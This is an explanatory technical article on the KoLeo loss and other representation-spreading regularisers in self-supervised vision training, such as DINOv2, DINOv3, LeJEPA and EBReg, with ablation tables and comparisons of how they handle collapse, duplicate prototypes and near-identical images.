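1. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from an image, then changes their colours or blurs them.
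2. The large crops go through a network called the teacher. All the crops go through a second network of the same design, the student.
3. Each network compares its vector for a crop with a long list of learnable vectors, the prototypes, and converts the similarity scores into probabilities.
4. The student's weights change so that its probabilities for one crop move closer to the teacher's for another crop of the same image.
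5. The teacher's weights move a little towards the student's, so they are a running average of past students.

The prototypes act as unlabelled classes. The student has to assign a small crop of a dog's ear to the same prototype as the whole dog, so it must learn features that link the ear to the dog.

The student and teacher can also agree without learning anything if they assign every image to the same prototype or spread every image's probability equally over all prototypes. DINO prevents the first by centring, which subtracts each prototype's average score from the teacher's scores, and the second by sharpening, which concentrates the teacher's probabilities on a few prototypes.

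DINOv2 replaces centring with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which starts from the teacher's table of probabilities for a batch, with one row per image and one column per prototype. The algorithm rescales the columns so that all prototypes have the same total, then rescales the rows so that each image's probabilities add up to one. It repeats both steps three times.

If every image had the same vector, all the rows would be identical, and the rescaling would give every prototype an equal probability. With 131,072 prototypes, the cross-entropy against this uniform target cannot fall below log 131,072, or about 11.8 nats. A network that sorts its images confidently and evenly can bring the loss close to zero. Complete collapse therefore has the highest loss of any state in which student and teacher agree.

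In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) likewise credit centring or Sinkhorn–Knopp with preventing collapse to a constant output. In DINOv2, switching from centring to Sinkhorn–Knopp left ImageNet accuracy unchanged.

The KoLeo loss acts earlier in the network. A vision transformer produces one vector for each small patch of the image, plus a class token, which is a vector that summarises the whole image. The KoLeo loss spreads out the student's class tokens before they are compared with the prototypes. It needs no target from the teacher (*XuanJian-DINOSAR*).

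Sinkhorn–Knopp and the KoLeo loss don't guarantee stable training, even together. Chalapathi, Sternlieb and colleagues (2026) used both in *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems*, where they trained models on very noisy electron-microscope images of single protein particles. The representations could still collapse when the model saw too many experimental images early in training. They solved this by making simulated images about 94% of each batch for the first 50,000 steps, then raising the experimental share to half over the next 50,000.

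### Two ablations of DINOv2

Oquab and colleagues built DINOv2 by adding changes one at a time to an earlier method, iBOT, using a large vision transformer and about 14 million images. Adding the KoLeo loss raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 78.9%. This test labels each image by the most similar labelled images, with no further training. Linear classifier accuracy rose less, from 81.9% to 82.5%.

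The gain of 2.3 points in nearest-neighbour accuracy was the largest from any single change, and about a quarter of the total rise from 72.9% to 82.0%. However, Oquab and colleagues chose their changes to improve this measure, and adding them in a different order might have divided the gains differently.

In the second test, they compared their best recipe with and without the KoLeo loss, in shorter runs than the final one.

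| Test | Without KoLeo | With KoLeo |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, finding photographs of the same landmark (mAP) | 55.6 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that mislead many classifiers | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| ADE20K, labelling every pixel (mIoU) | 47.2 | 47.1 |

The retrieval score, mean average precision (mAP), is higher when the correct matches appear nearer the top of the search results. The segmentation score, mIoU, measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

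This pattern fits how the loss works. Retrieval ranks images by the distances between their vectors, which the loss changes directly. A linear classifier can give more weight to directions in which the vectors barely differ, so it depends less on even spacing. Segmentation uses the patch vectors, which the loss does not act on directly. Another term in DINOv2's loss, which trains the student to predict the teacher's output for hidden patches, had the opposite effect, raising segmentation from 44.2 to 47.1 and leaving retrieval almost unchanged (64.3 without it, 63.9 with it).

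The retrieval gain is large, but it was measured on only one set of landmarks, and the scores have no error ranges. The choice of training images mattered about as much as the term did. In a separate comparison, the Oxford score was 54.3 after training on random web images and 64.6 after training on the same number of curated ones.

*On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2024) tested the KoLeo loss on smaller models, adding it on images to a variant of iBOT trained on ImageNet. With about 2,000 to 10,000 prototypes, the loss lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy, though by less as the number of prototypes grew. Oquab and colleagues had raised the number to 128,000 before they added the loss. Its benefit may therefore depend on having many prototypes, but the two studies also used different amounts of data.

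### What a group of 16 can detect

*DINOv3* applied the KoLeo loss to a model with 6.7 billion parameters instead of 1.1 billion. It used batches of 4,096 images spread over 256 processors, computed the loss in groups of 16 images, and gave it a weight of 0.1. Each group has 120 pairs of images, so across the 256 groups the loss compares 30,720 of the batch's 8.4 million pairs, or about 0.4%.

Complete collapse is easy to detect in a group of this size, because all the vectors are close together. Whether a smaller cluster is detected depends on how common it is. The table uses the earlier formula for classmates to give the chance that a member of a tight cluster has another member in its group.

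| Cluster's share of all images | Chance in a group of 16 | Chance in the whole batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 34% |

The loss pushes hard against a cluster that holds a tenth of the data but barely affects one that holds a thousandth. It also detects unused directions poorly, because 16 vectors can reach the lowest possible loss while spanning only 15 of DINOv3's 4,096 dimensions.

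Small groups may have an advantage, though. Self-distillation draws similar images towards the same prototypes. In a group of 4,096, an image's nearest neighbour will often show the same kind of object, and the KoLeo loss pushes the two apart. In a group of 16, the nearest neighbour usually shows something else, so the two objectives conflict less often.

The KoLeo loss did not stop the patch vectors from degrading during DINOv3's long training. Accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation began to worsen after about 200,000 steps, as the patch vectors grew more similar to the class token. DINOv3 remedied this with a separate loss, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

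Several models from 2026 keep the KoLeo loss at a weight of 0.1, including the electron-microscopy models of Chalapathi and colleagues and the spatial-vision model in *DINOcular* (2026). *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses it in every model, from small to very large transformers, with batches of 512 or 1,024. Its experiments compare training with and without the hidden-patch objective, so they provide no evidence about the KoLeo loss. The shared weight probably reflects a common recipe more than separate tuning in each project.

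### When prototypes coincide

Balancing the prototypes prevents complete collapse but still allows partial collapse. Govindarajan and colleagues examined published models and treated two prototypes as the same if the angle between them was less than about 13 degrees. In a small transformer trained with a variant of DINO, only 1,157 of 65,536 prototypes were distinct. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, applied the same test to more models, including DINOv2, which has one set of prototypes for whole images and another for patches.

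| Model | Prototypes | Distinct prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DINO variant, small transformer | 65,536 | 1,157 |
| iBOT, large transformer | 8,192 | 969 |
| DINOv2, whole images | 131,072 | 2,556 |
| DINOv2, patches | 131,072 | 110,201 |
| CAPI, patches only | 16,384 | 16,383 |

Duplicating prototypes is an easy way to satisfy the balancing rule. Suppose half of all images form one cluster, two other clusters hold a quarter each, and the model has four prototypes. The rule requires each prototype to receive a quarter of the images. The network could split the large cluster into two meaningful halves, but it could also place two identical prototypes there and divide the images between them. In line with this, Govindarajan and colleagues found that prototypes with more copies tended to receive more of the data.

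Spreading out the image representations does not stop many prototypes from becoming duplicates. DINOv2 was trained with the KoLeo loss on its class tokens and still ended with 2,556 distinct prototypes for whole images. When Govindarajan and colleagues trained small transformers on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal photographs, they counted 1,804 distinct prototypes without the loss and 1,843 with it.

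They therefore applied the same loss to the prototypes, pushing each one away from its nearest neighbour. To save time, the program splits the prototypes at random into smaller groups and searches for neighbours within each. With a weight of 0.1, the number of distinct prototypes on iNaturalist rose to 7,895 out of 8,192.

On ImageNet the effect on accuracy was small. The table compares models with 8,192 prototypes, before and after the addition of this loss.

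| Test | Small transformer | Base transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 75.3% → 75.5% | 78.7% → 78.8% |
| Linear classifier | 77.9% → 77.9% | 80.3% → 80.5% |
| Five labelled images per class | 60.6% → 61.1% | 68.3% → 69.1% |
| One labelled image per class | 40.7% → 41.6% | 51.6% → 52.5% |
| Average on other datasets | 85.5% → 85.6% | 87.3% → 86.6% |

The gains were largest when the classifier had few labelled images, but the larger model lost 0.7 points in transfer. Govindarajan and colleagues saw the same trade-off in other methods that improve learning from a few examples. They suggest that some of the features involved are too specific to ImageNet, but they do not claim to have explained the trade-off.

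The loss helped more on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species, many of them with few photographs. A model with 1,804 distinct prototypes has to group several species under one prototype. Applying the loss to prototypes raised the small transformer's linear accuracy from 50.1% to 51.1% and its average accuracy on other datasets from 71.8% to 72.0%.

Arteaga and colleagues think the extra loss only treats a symptom. Its weight must be set carefully, because a low weight leaves duplicate prototypes and a high weight can harm the rest of the network. They attribute the duplicates to training the prototypes and the network on one shared loss, which rewards early shortcuts. Their method fits the prototypes separately, as the centres of a Gaussian mixture that they update as the representations change. This eliminated the duplicates without a regulariser and improved accuracy in several settings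 but not all.

CAPI, which partly separates the two kinds of training, also kept nearly all its prototypes distinct. This supports their diagnosis, although CAPI trains only on patches, and DINOv2's patch prototypes also had far fewer duplicates than its whole-image prototypes. It is less clear how much the duplicates matter. DINOv2's features are strong even though 98% of its whole-image prototypes are redundant, and removing duplicates in smaller models changed most scores by less than a point.

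### Near-identical images

The KoLeo push grows as two vectors approach each other, so a few near-duplicate images can dominate it. Before training, Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images, removed most near-duplicates with a copy-detection program, and then selected the images most similar to those in several curated collections. The final dataset had 142 million images.

This is harder with medical images. Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue, and a scan of one slide is so large that researchers cut it into thousands of small tiles. Tissue patterns repeat and the stains vary little in colour, so many tiles look alike without being copies.

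Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues (2024) replaced the KoLeo loss in Virchow2, a pathology model trained on 3.1 million slides. They point out that similar tiles can make the loss extremely large, and that nobody has studied the best value of the small constant that keeps it finite. They also object that the usual implementation compares only tiles on the same processor, so the hardware determines how many tiles are compared. Virchow2 trained with 4,096 tiles on 512 processors, so each tile would have had only seven others as possible neighbours.

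Their replacement estimates the density around each vector from its similarity to all the others, a method called kernel density estimation (KDE). As a loss to minimise, it is

L_KDE = (1/n) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(κ z_i · z_j),

where the vectors z have length one and κ, which sets how quickly the influence of a neighbour fades with distance, is 5. The inner sum includes the vector itself, which keeps the push bounded. Take two tiles at distance 0.01 in an otherwise well-spread group of 64. Each tile's own term in the KoLeo loss pushes it away with a force of 100/n, but the corresponding force under KDE is only about 0.02/n. KDE thus tolerates near-identical tiles and mainly separates broader crowds.

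Zimmermann and colleagues tested the change in a smaller model with 1,024 tiles per batch, on seven classification tasks. KDE alone slightly improved performance on data from outside the training source. The gain was larger when they combined KDE with a new cropping method that avoids distorting cell shapes, although that method alone had slightly lowered the score. They caution that effects at this scale may not persist in long training runs. The argument about stability is therefore a stronger reason to use KDE than the measured gain in accuracy.

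Other pathology models have since adopted the KDE term. *HistoTx* (2026) gives it a weight of 0.05. *HERO* (2026), a model with 1.1 billion parameters, uses it because it stays stable when many tiles in a batch look alike. *HERO* also reduces repetition in the data by sorting 1.1 billion tiles into 10,000 clusters by appearance and capping the number taken from each, which left 500 million tiles and kept the rare patterns in full. *HERO* compares its model with others that differ in data, design and training, so its results do not show how much the KDE term contributed.

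Some work still uses the original KoLeo loss. *Learning latent progression states from spatial heterogeneity in uterine histopathology* (2026), for example, describes using it as part of the DINOv2 recipe to train an existing pathology model further.

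## How does it compare with other ways of spreading representations?

The KDE term in the pathology model Virchow2 is one of several replacements for the KoLeo loss. They all spread vectors out, but each uses a different statistic of the batch, so they respond differently to near-identical vectors and to unused directions. Direct comparisons mostly show small differences in accuracy, and the most accurate method varies by task.

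### Nearest neighbours or all pairs

The closest relative of the KoLeo loss drops the logarithm. The max-min loss is minus the average distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour:

L_MM = −(1/n) Σ min_{j≠i} d(x_i, x_j).

If both losses use the same distance d, Tokarchuk and colleagues link them by

L_MM ≤ −exp(−L_KoLeo) ≤ L_KoLeo − 1.

The first step is the earlier result that a low KoLeo loss guarantees a large average distance between nearest neighbours. The second step holds because e^x is at least 1 + x. A large average distance does not guarantee a low KoLeo loss, since one pair of identical representations in a batch of 256 makes the loss infinite but barely changes the average distance.

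Without the logarithm, the push between two vectors no longer grows as they get closer. If d is the angle between them, each vector's own term pushes it with strength 1/n at any angle. If d is the squared distance, as in some versions, the push fades to zero as the distance does.

The uniformity loss that Wang and Isola proposed in 2020 uses every pair of vectors instead:

L_WI = log [ (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j exp(−t‖x_i − x_j‖²) ].

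The exponential is a kernel, a measure of similarity that falls with distance, and t sets how quickly it falls. Tokarchuk and colleagues show that lowering such a loss on the unit sphere brings the vectors closer to a uniform distribution in a precise sense. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a distribution p and the uniform distribution u is

MMD² = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, U) + E k(U, U′),

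where X and X′ are independent draws from p, U and U′ are independent draws from u, and k is the kernel. If k depends only on the angle between its arguments, the average of k(x, U) is the same for every x, because the uniform distribution looks the same from every point. The last two terms then reduce to a constant, and only the average similarity between vectors remains. That average is what the loss lowers. (The result needs a positive definite kernel, which rules out a Gaussian of the angle, though a Gaussian of the straight-line distance qualifies.)

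The kernel loss does little to separate near-duplicates. With t = 1, it pushes two vectors at distance 0.01 apart along the sphere about 1/17 as strongly as two at distance 1.32, whereas the KoLeo loss pushes the closer pair apart about 175 times more strongly. The kernel loss also responds weakly to unused directions. For a large batch spread uniformly over s directions, it is about −2 + 2/s at t = 1, so filling only 100 of 512 directions raises it by 0.016 compared with filling all 512, while complete collapse raises it by 2.

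### Means and covariances

VICReg, a label-free method from 2021, keeps the standard deviation of each coordinate above a set floor and penalises the squared covariances between coordinates. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, explain why this works as an entropy term. For a covariance matrix Σ,

log det Σ ≈ Σ_i log Σ_ii − ½ Σ_{i≠j} Σ_ij² / (Σ_ii Σ_jj).

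The log-determinant of the representations' covariance matrix Σ can be approximated by one sum that rewards variance and another that penalises covariance, much as VICReg does. Up to constants, log det Σ is the entropy of a Gaussian with covariance Σ, so VICReg approximately raises the entropy that the representations would have if they were Gaussian. For any other distribution with the same covariance, this value is only an upper limit on the entropy.

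The gap between the limit and the true entropy can be infinite. *Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vectors that lie only on the coordinate axes, at +√d or −√d, with equal probability. Their mean is zero and their covariance is the identity, so VICReg's penalties are zero. But in 512 dimensions, every image sits at one of only 1,024 points. A random batch of 256 would contain about 32 identical pairs, which the KoLeo loss would penalise heavily.

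Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization*, use a related statistic to replace the KoLeo loss in DINOv2. Their coding rate is

R(Σ) = ½ log det(I + (d/ε²) Σ),

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a constant that the researcher chooses. For Gaussian representations this equals the information that survives after adding noise of variance ε²/d to every coordinate, the same quantity as in the earlier discussion of smoothed entropy. The added identity keeps the value at zero under complete collapse, where log det Σ would be minus infinity.

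The coding rate is much more sensitive to unused directions than the distance-based losses. With d = 256 and ε = 1, the rate is 88.7 nats for unit vectors spread evenly over all 256 directions and 70.3 nats for vectors spread evenly over half of them. But the covariance of n vectors covers at most n − 1 directions. In a group of 16, the size DINOv3 uses for its KoLeo loss, the coding rate could not be used to distinguish a network that fills 15 directions from one that fills thousands.

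### Random projections

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, asks for a complete distribution, the standard Gaussian, and not just a covariance. A full test in hundreds of dimensions would be impractical, so its regulariser, SIGReg, draws K random directions, projects the batch onto each one, and tests whether the resulting numbers look like draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian:

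SIGReg = (n/K) Σ_k ∫ w(t) |φ_k(t) − e^{−t²/2}|² dt.

Here φ_k(t) is the average of e^{its} over the projected values s, i is the imaginary unit, and w is a weight that keeps the integral finite. The characteristic function φ completely determines a distribution, and for the standard Gaussian it equals e^{−t²/2}. If every possible projection has this characteristic function, the whole distribution is Gaussian.

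A finite batch can pass SIGReg even when its vectors leave many directions of the space unused. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 vectors with 64 coordinates that spanned only 48 or 32 directions, then adjusted the vectors within those directions to minimise SIGReg. At a threshold that accepts 95% of truly Gaussian batches, SIGReg accepted all of the 48-direction batches and 90% of the 32-direction ones.

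A random direction almost always lies partly inside the filled subspace, so the projections still form a bell curve of roughly the right width. For data that fill r of d directions, the variance of the projected values differs from one projection to another, with a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). At r = 48 and d = 64 this is 0.010. Sampling noise adds about 2/n, or 0.008 for 256 vectors, which is nearly as much. Drawing more projections changes neither number. A batch of 1,024 cuts the noise to 0.002. At that size, SIGReg rejected the batches that filled only 48 directions.

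The fault shows much sooner in the cosines between pairs of vectors. Das and Chaudhari prove that n vectors confined to r directions have an average squared cosine of at least (n/r − 1)/(n − 1). For r = 48 and n = 256 this is 0.0170, whereas Gaussian batches average 0.0156 with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. In their tests, a penalty that matches all the pairwise cosines to their distribution under uniformity rejected every collapsed batch. It also rose more than sixfold when one image in a batch of 256 appeared twice, whereas SIGReg rose by 0.8%.

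Projections and kernels turn out to be two ways of computing the same thing. Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *KERJEPA*, prove that the average of SIGReg over all directions is an MMD from the Gaussian, with a kernel close to

1 / √(1 + 4γ‖x − y‖² / (2d − 3)),

where γ is a constant. This kernel falls off slowly, and more slowly still as d grows, which helps to explain why a single duplicate hardly affects SIGReg. The exact kernel version compares all pairs, so its cost grows with n². The projected version grows with n·K and adds random noise to the gradient.

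*SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues, 2026) kept the projections but changed the target to the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. A follow-up, *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026), replaced the projections with the equivalent exact kernel, which isolates the effect of projection noise. Linear-evaluation accuracy rose from 71.22% to 72.17% on ImageNet-100 and from 72.13% to 76.78% on Galaxy10, a set of galaxy photographs. The exact version also takes less computation than the usual 1,024 projections when the batch is smaller than 1,024.

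### A learned score

EBReg, a method from Kappiyath and colleagues, trains a small second network instead of computing a fixed statistic. This network estimates the score of the smoothed representations, which is the gradient of their log-density and points towards crowded regions. It learns by predicting the noise added to each vector. The main network then moves each vector against the score, towards less crowded regions. If the estimated score were exact, this would be gradient ascent on the entropy of the smoothed representations.

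They prove that exact collapse is nevertheless a stationary point. Suppose the representations do not vary at all in some direction q. After smoothing, the only variation along q comes from the noise ε, and the score there has the component

−(q · ε)/σ,

which points back to the centre. Training pushes each vector the opposite way, further along its own noise. Because the noise is positive as often as negative, the pushes average to zero, and nothing drives the vectors apart.

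The second half of the theorem shows that this point is unstable. If the representations have a small variance δ² along q, the average update increases it at a relative rate proportional to 1/(δ² + σ²). The proof assumes an exact score and a Gaussian spread along q that is independent of the other directions. Kappiyath and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee recovery in real training.

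The KoLeo loss also does not push identical vectors apart, because the safeguard in the code removes the gradient. This is hard to avoid, since any smooth loss that treats all vectors alike gives identical vectors the same gradient. It can move them in the same way but cannot separate them.

If the whole cloud of vectors shrinks to a width δ, the KoLeo push grows like 1/δ, while the EBReg push shrinks in proportion to δ. If only one direction flattens while the others stay wide, both pushes along it are proportional to δ, because each vector is then separated from its nearest neighbour almost entirely along the wide directions. With EBReg's default σ of 4.5 and coordinates with a variance of about 1, the relative growth rate of a nearly flat direction is only about 5% higher than that of an ordinary one. This is a small advantage when the total variance is fixed, because a direction then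 has to outgrow the others to regain its share.

The table compares the terms on a batch of 256 vectors with 256 coordinates. The computation figures include only the multiplications needed for the main statistic.

| Term | Statistic | Cost | Near-duplicates | Unused directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoLeo, max-min | Nearest neighbour | 8 million | Strong push (KoLeo only) | Weak response |
| Uniformity loss | All pairs, through a kernel | 8 million | Weak | Weak |
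| Coding rate | Covariance | 14 million | Weak | Strong if the batch is large enough |
| SIGReg | 1,024 random projections | 67 million | Weak | Weak unless the batch is large |
| EBReg | Learned score | 13.6% more training time than SIGReg | Weak, because noise hides them | Slow growth from any remaining variance |

All these methods need little computation compared with the main network. Tokarchuk and colleagues timed several losses on 20,000 free vectors with no network attached. The KoLeo loss ran at 90.5 steps per second and a kernel loss at 79.4.

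### Direct comparisons

In the synthetic tests by Tokarchuk and colleagues, described earlier, nearest-neighbour losses worked better for vectors that were already spread, and all-pairs losses worked better for clumped ones. The team then gave each of 200 ImageNet classes a unit vector, called a prototype, spread the prototypes with each loss, and measured how accurately a network could classify images by them. Two of the losses were new. The sliced loss projects the vectors onto a random circle around the sphere and moves them towards even spacing there. The Lloyd loss draws random points on the sphere and pulls the nearest vector towards each one.

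| Loss | 50 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoLeo | 41.78% | 43.12% | 42.37% |
| Max-min, squared distance | 42.59% | 42.96% | 43.27% |
| Max-min, angle | 41.72% | 43.47% | 42.90% |
| All pairs, Gaussian kernel | 43.87% | 42.73% | 34.53% |
| Lloyd | 41.69% | 42.42% | 43.09% |
| Sliced | 40.76% | 42.34% | 42.92% |

The KoLeo loss was never the best, but most gaps are around a point and the accuracies have no error ranges. The exception is the kernel loss in 200 dimensions, which lost about 8 points even though its prototypes had reached the best possible spread, with every pair about 90.3 degrees apart. Better spread therefore did not improve classification in this case. The KoLeo loss has the same minimum but had not reached it.

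Tokarchuk and colleagues tested ways of spreading word vectors in machine translation, but did not test the KoLeo loss. They scored Romanian-to-English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. An ordinary model scored 31.4. Keeping the word vectors on the unit sphere, with no spreading term, raised this to 32.2, and the best spreading terms reached 32.4. The sliced loss raised the smallest angle between two word vectors from 0.001 to 0.435 radians, yet it scored the same as the Lloyd loss, which left that angle at 0.001. From English to German, the sliced loss scored 33.5, slightly below the 33.7 of the model with no spreading term.

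Wu and colleagues compared DINOv2 with their simplified version, SimDINOv2, after 100 passes through ImageNet.

| Test | Base transformer | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 76.0% → 78.1% | 80.8% → 81.1% |
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 77.2% → 79.7% | 82.0% → 82.4% |
| ADE20K, labelling every pixel (mIoU) | 32.5 → 36.9 | 41.0 → 41.8 |

The simplified version performed better in every comparison, though by much less with the larger network. These results cannot show that the coding rate works better than the KoLeo loss, because SimDINOv2 also dropped the prototypes, the Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing and the conversion to probabilities, and instead compares the student's and teacher's vectors directly.

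Wu and colleagues criticise the KoLeo loss for needing large batches, because nearest-neighbour entropy estimates converge slowly in high dimensions. This criticism applies more to the estimate than to the loss, and DINOv3 trained successfully with groups of 16.

Kappiyath and colleagues tested EBReg on ImageNet against methods that shared the same network and training set-up.

| Network | Method | Linear-evaluation accuracy | Effective rank |
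|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | 68.02% | 1,368 |
| ResNet-50 | SIGReg | 66.42% | 1,256 |
| ResNet-50 | EBReg | 67.92% | 1,431 |
| Large transformer | SIGReg | 75.32% | 648 |
| Large transformer | Denoising autoencoder, 1,600 epochs | 75.00% | not reported |
| Large transformer | EBReg | 75.57% | 759 |

All but the autoencoder trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). EBReg's best-known accuracy, 75.57%, is 0.25 points above SIGReg's, a difference of 125 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Changing EBReg's settings had much larger effects. On ResNet-50, lowering σ from 4.5 to 4.25 lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and doubling the number of score updates lowered it by 9.6. EBReg's higher effective rank is a more consistent result than its higher accuracy. In a separate test on a very large transformer, adding EBReg to an existing method raised the rank from 527 to 957, while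 accuracy rose only from 79.33% to 79.41%. None of these comparisons included the KoLeo loss.

Results from different papers cannot fill that gap, because their networks and training recipes differ too much. The LeJEPA baseline of Nicollier and colleagues reached 59.2% on ImageNet with a base transformer after 100 epochs, 16 points below the SIGReg baseline of Kappiyath and colleagues, which used a large one. That difference is many times larger than the gain that either paper reports for its new term.

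### A fixed target or only more entropy

LeJEPA and SPHERE-JEPA specify the distribution that the representations should have. The KoLeo loss and EBReg only raise entropy and leave the shape to the rest of the training. (Yann LeCun is a co-author of both LeJEPA and EBReg.)

In theory, maximising entropy and matching a target distribution largely coincide. At a fixed scale, entropy is highest for either the uniform distribution on the sphere or the isotropic Gaussian, depending on whether the length or the variance of the vectors is fixed. These two targets have the same distribution of directions, because an isotropic Gaussian vector scaled to length one is uniform on the sphere. Zhao and colleagues show that an idealised LeJEPA and ordinary contrastive learning share this target of uniform directions.

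In practice, the regularisers differ for networks that never reach the optimum. The agreement loss, which pulls two views of an image together, always works against a perfect spread, and the regulariser determines which departures from that spread are penalised only lightly.

The argument for a target distribution is that a developer who does not know what users will do with the representations might choose the distribution that minimises the largest error over a class of tasks. For a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights, that distribution has equal variance in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun concluded that an isotropic Gaussian is the best choice for both this predictor and nearest-neighbour prediction. Nicollier and colleagues extended the analysis to distributions on curved surfaces such as the sphere, where the uniform distribution is best for nearest-neighbour prediction.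 Under a Gaussian, a point's neighbours lie mostly on the side nearer the centre, which biases the prediction, while on a uniformly covered sphere they surround the point evenly. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) arrives at the Gaussian by deriving SIGReg as a relaxation of the maximum-entropy principle.

Das and Chaudhari object that real tasks are not worst cases. They also argue that the Gaussian target conflicts with the agreement loss, because a Gaussian vector's length is independent of its direction, while the agreement loss makes length depend on direction. If all views of image i have length ρ_i, the loss is proportional to Σ ρ_i² D_i, where D_i measures how much the directions of the views differ. Suppose two images have D = 0.1 and D = 0.4, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2. The sum is 1.7 if the second image gets the longer vector and 0.8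 if the first does. Training therefore gives shorter vectors to images whose views differ more in direction.

Their experiment supports this. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths and on the angles between images, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 78.92% to 81.00%, averaged over three runs. Adding a penalty that forced length and direction to be independent, as a true Gaussian requires, lowered accuracy to 79.98%. A target can thus be too strict, though their best method still used targets for both lengths and angles.

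Zimmermann and colleagues, in the KerJEPA study, doubt that the exact target distribution matters much. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they trained towards either a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. With one kernel, accuracy was 91.31% for the Gaussian and 91.18% for the Laplace; with another, it was 91.90% and 91.12%. They also point out that the regulariser acts on the output of the projector, which users discard after training, so the representations people use need not follow the target. They suggest that the gains may come from training with vectors of unrestricted length rather than from the Gaussian itself. Having a target also did not always prevent collapse in their student–teacher set-up, where several runs collapsed unless the researchers also standardised the vectors that the student had to match.

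Tests comparing Gaussian and uniform targets also gave mixed results. SPHERE-JEPA, which uses a uniform target, beat LeJEPA, which uses a Gaussian one, by 1.8 points in linear evaluation on the full ImageNet, in a single run. In comparisons with four runs each, SPHERE-JEPA lost by 1.2 points on ImageNet-100 with a ResNet-18 and by 2.9 on Galaxy10, but won by 1.2 on ImageNet-100 with a small transformer. Because the better target on ImageNet-100 depended on the network, these results are weak evidence that any one shape is optimal.

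### When spreading separates the wrong examples

A uniform distribution has no clusters, but many uses of representations depend on them. A spreading term without labels pushes apart two photographs of different beagles as it would any other pair. This can greatly reduce retrieval accuracy, which fell from 84.4% to 41.5% under a heavy KoLeo weight in the earlier experiment by El-Nouby and colleagues.

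Nicollier and colleagues tested the objection in their second paper, using three losses that all target the uniform distribution. Two of them, the MMD and the related kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), penalise the average similarity over all pairs. The third estimates the KL divergence from the uniform distribution and takes a logarithm for each vector separately, as the KDE term in Virchow2 does. The table includes the best MMD or KSD result in each column.

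| Loss | ImageNet-100, linear | Galaxy10, linear | Textures, correct first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projections | 71.22% | 72.13% | 88.7% |
| Best of MMD and KSD | 72.55% | 77.21% | 92.0% |
| KL | 67.72% | 75.76% | 95.3% |

Of the three losses, the KL loss gave the worst results at recognising ImageNet classes and the best at finding another view of the same computer-generated texture. In the texture task every image is its own category, so separating it from all the others does no harm. Nicollier and colleagues conclude that the KL loss breaks up the local clusters that classification depends on. However, they gave it a weight of 0.5 and the other two a weight of 0.05, so the larger weight may explain part of the gap.

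The form of the KL loss may also explain this. Its gradient divides the pushes on each vector by their total, so most of the force comes from the most similar vectors in the batch, which often belong to the same class. As the kernel narrows, only the nearest neighbour counts, and the loss approaches a nearest-neighbour loss like KoLeo. KoLeo should therefore have the same weakness in large batches, but less so in small groups, where vectors rarely share a class. It should also have the same strength, which is consistent with its 8-point gain in DINOv2 on finding photographs of the same landmark.
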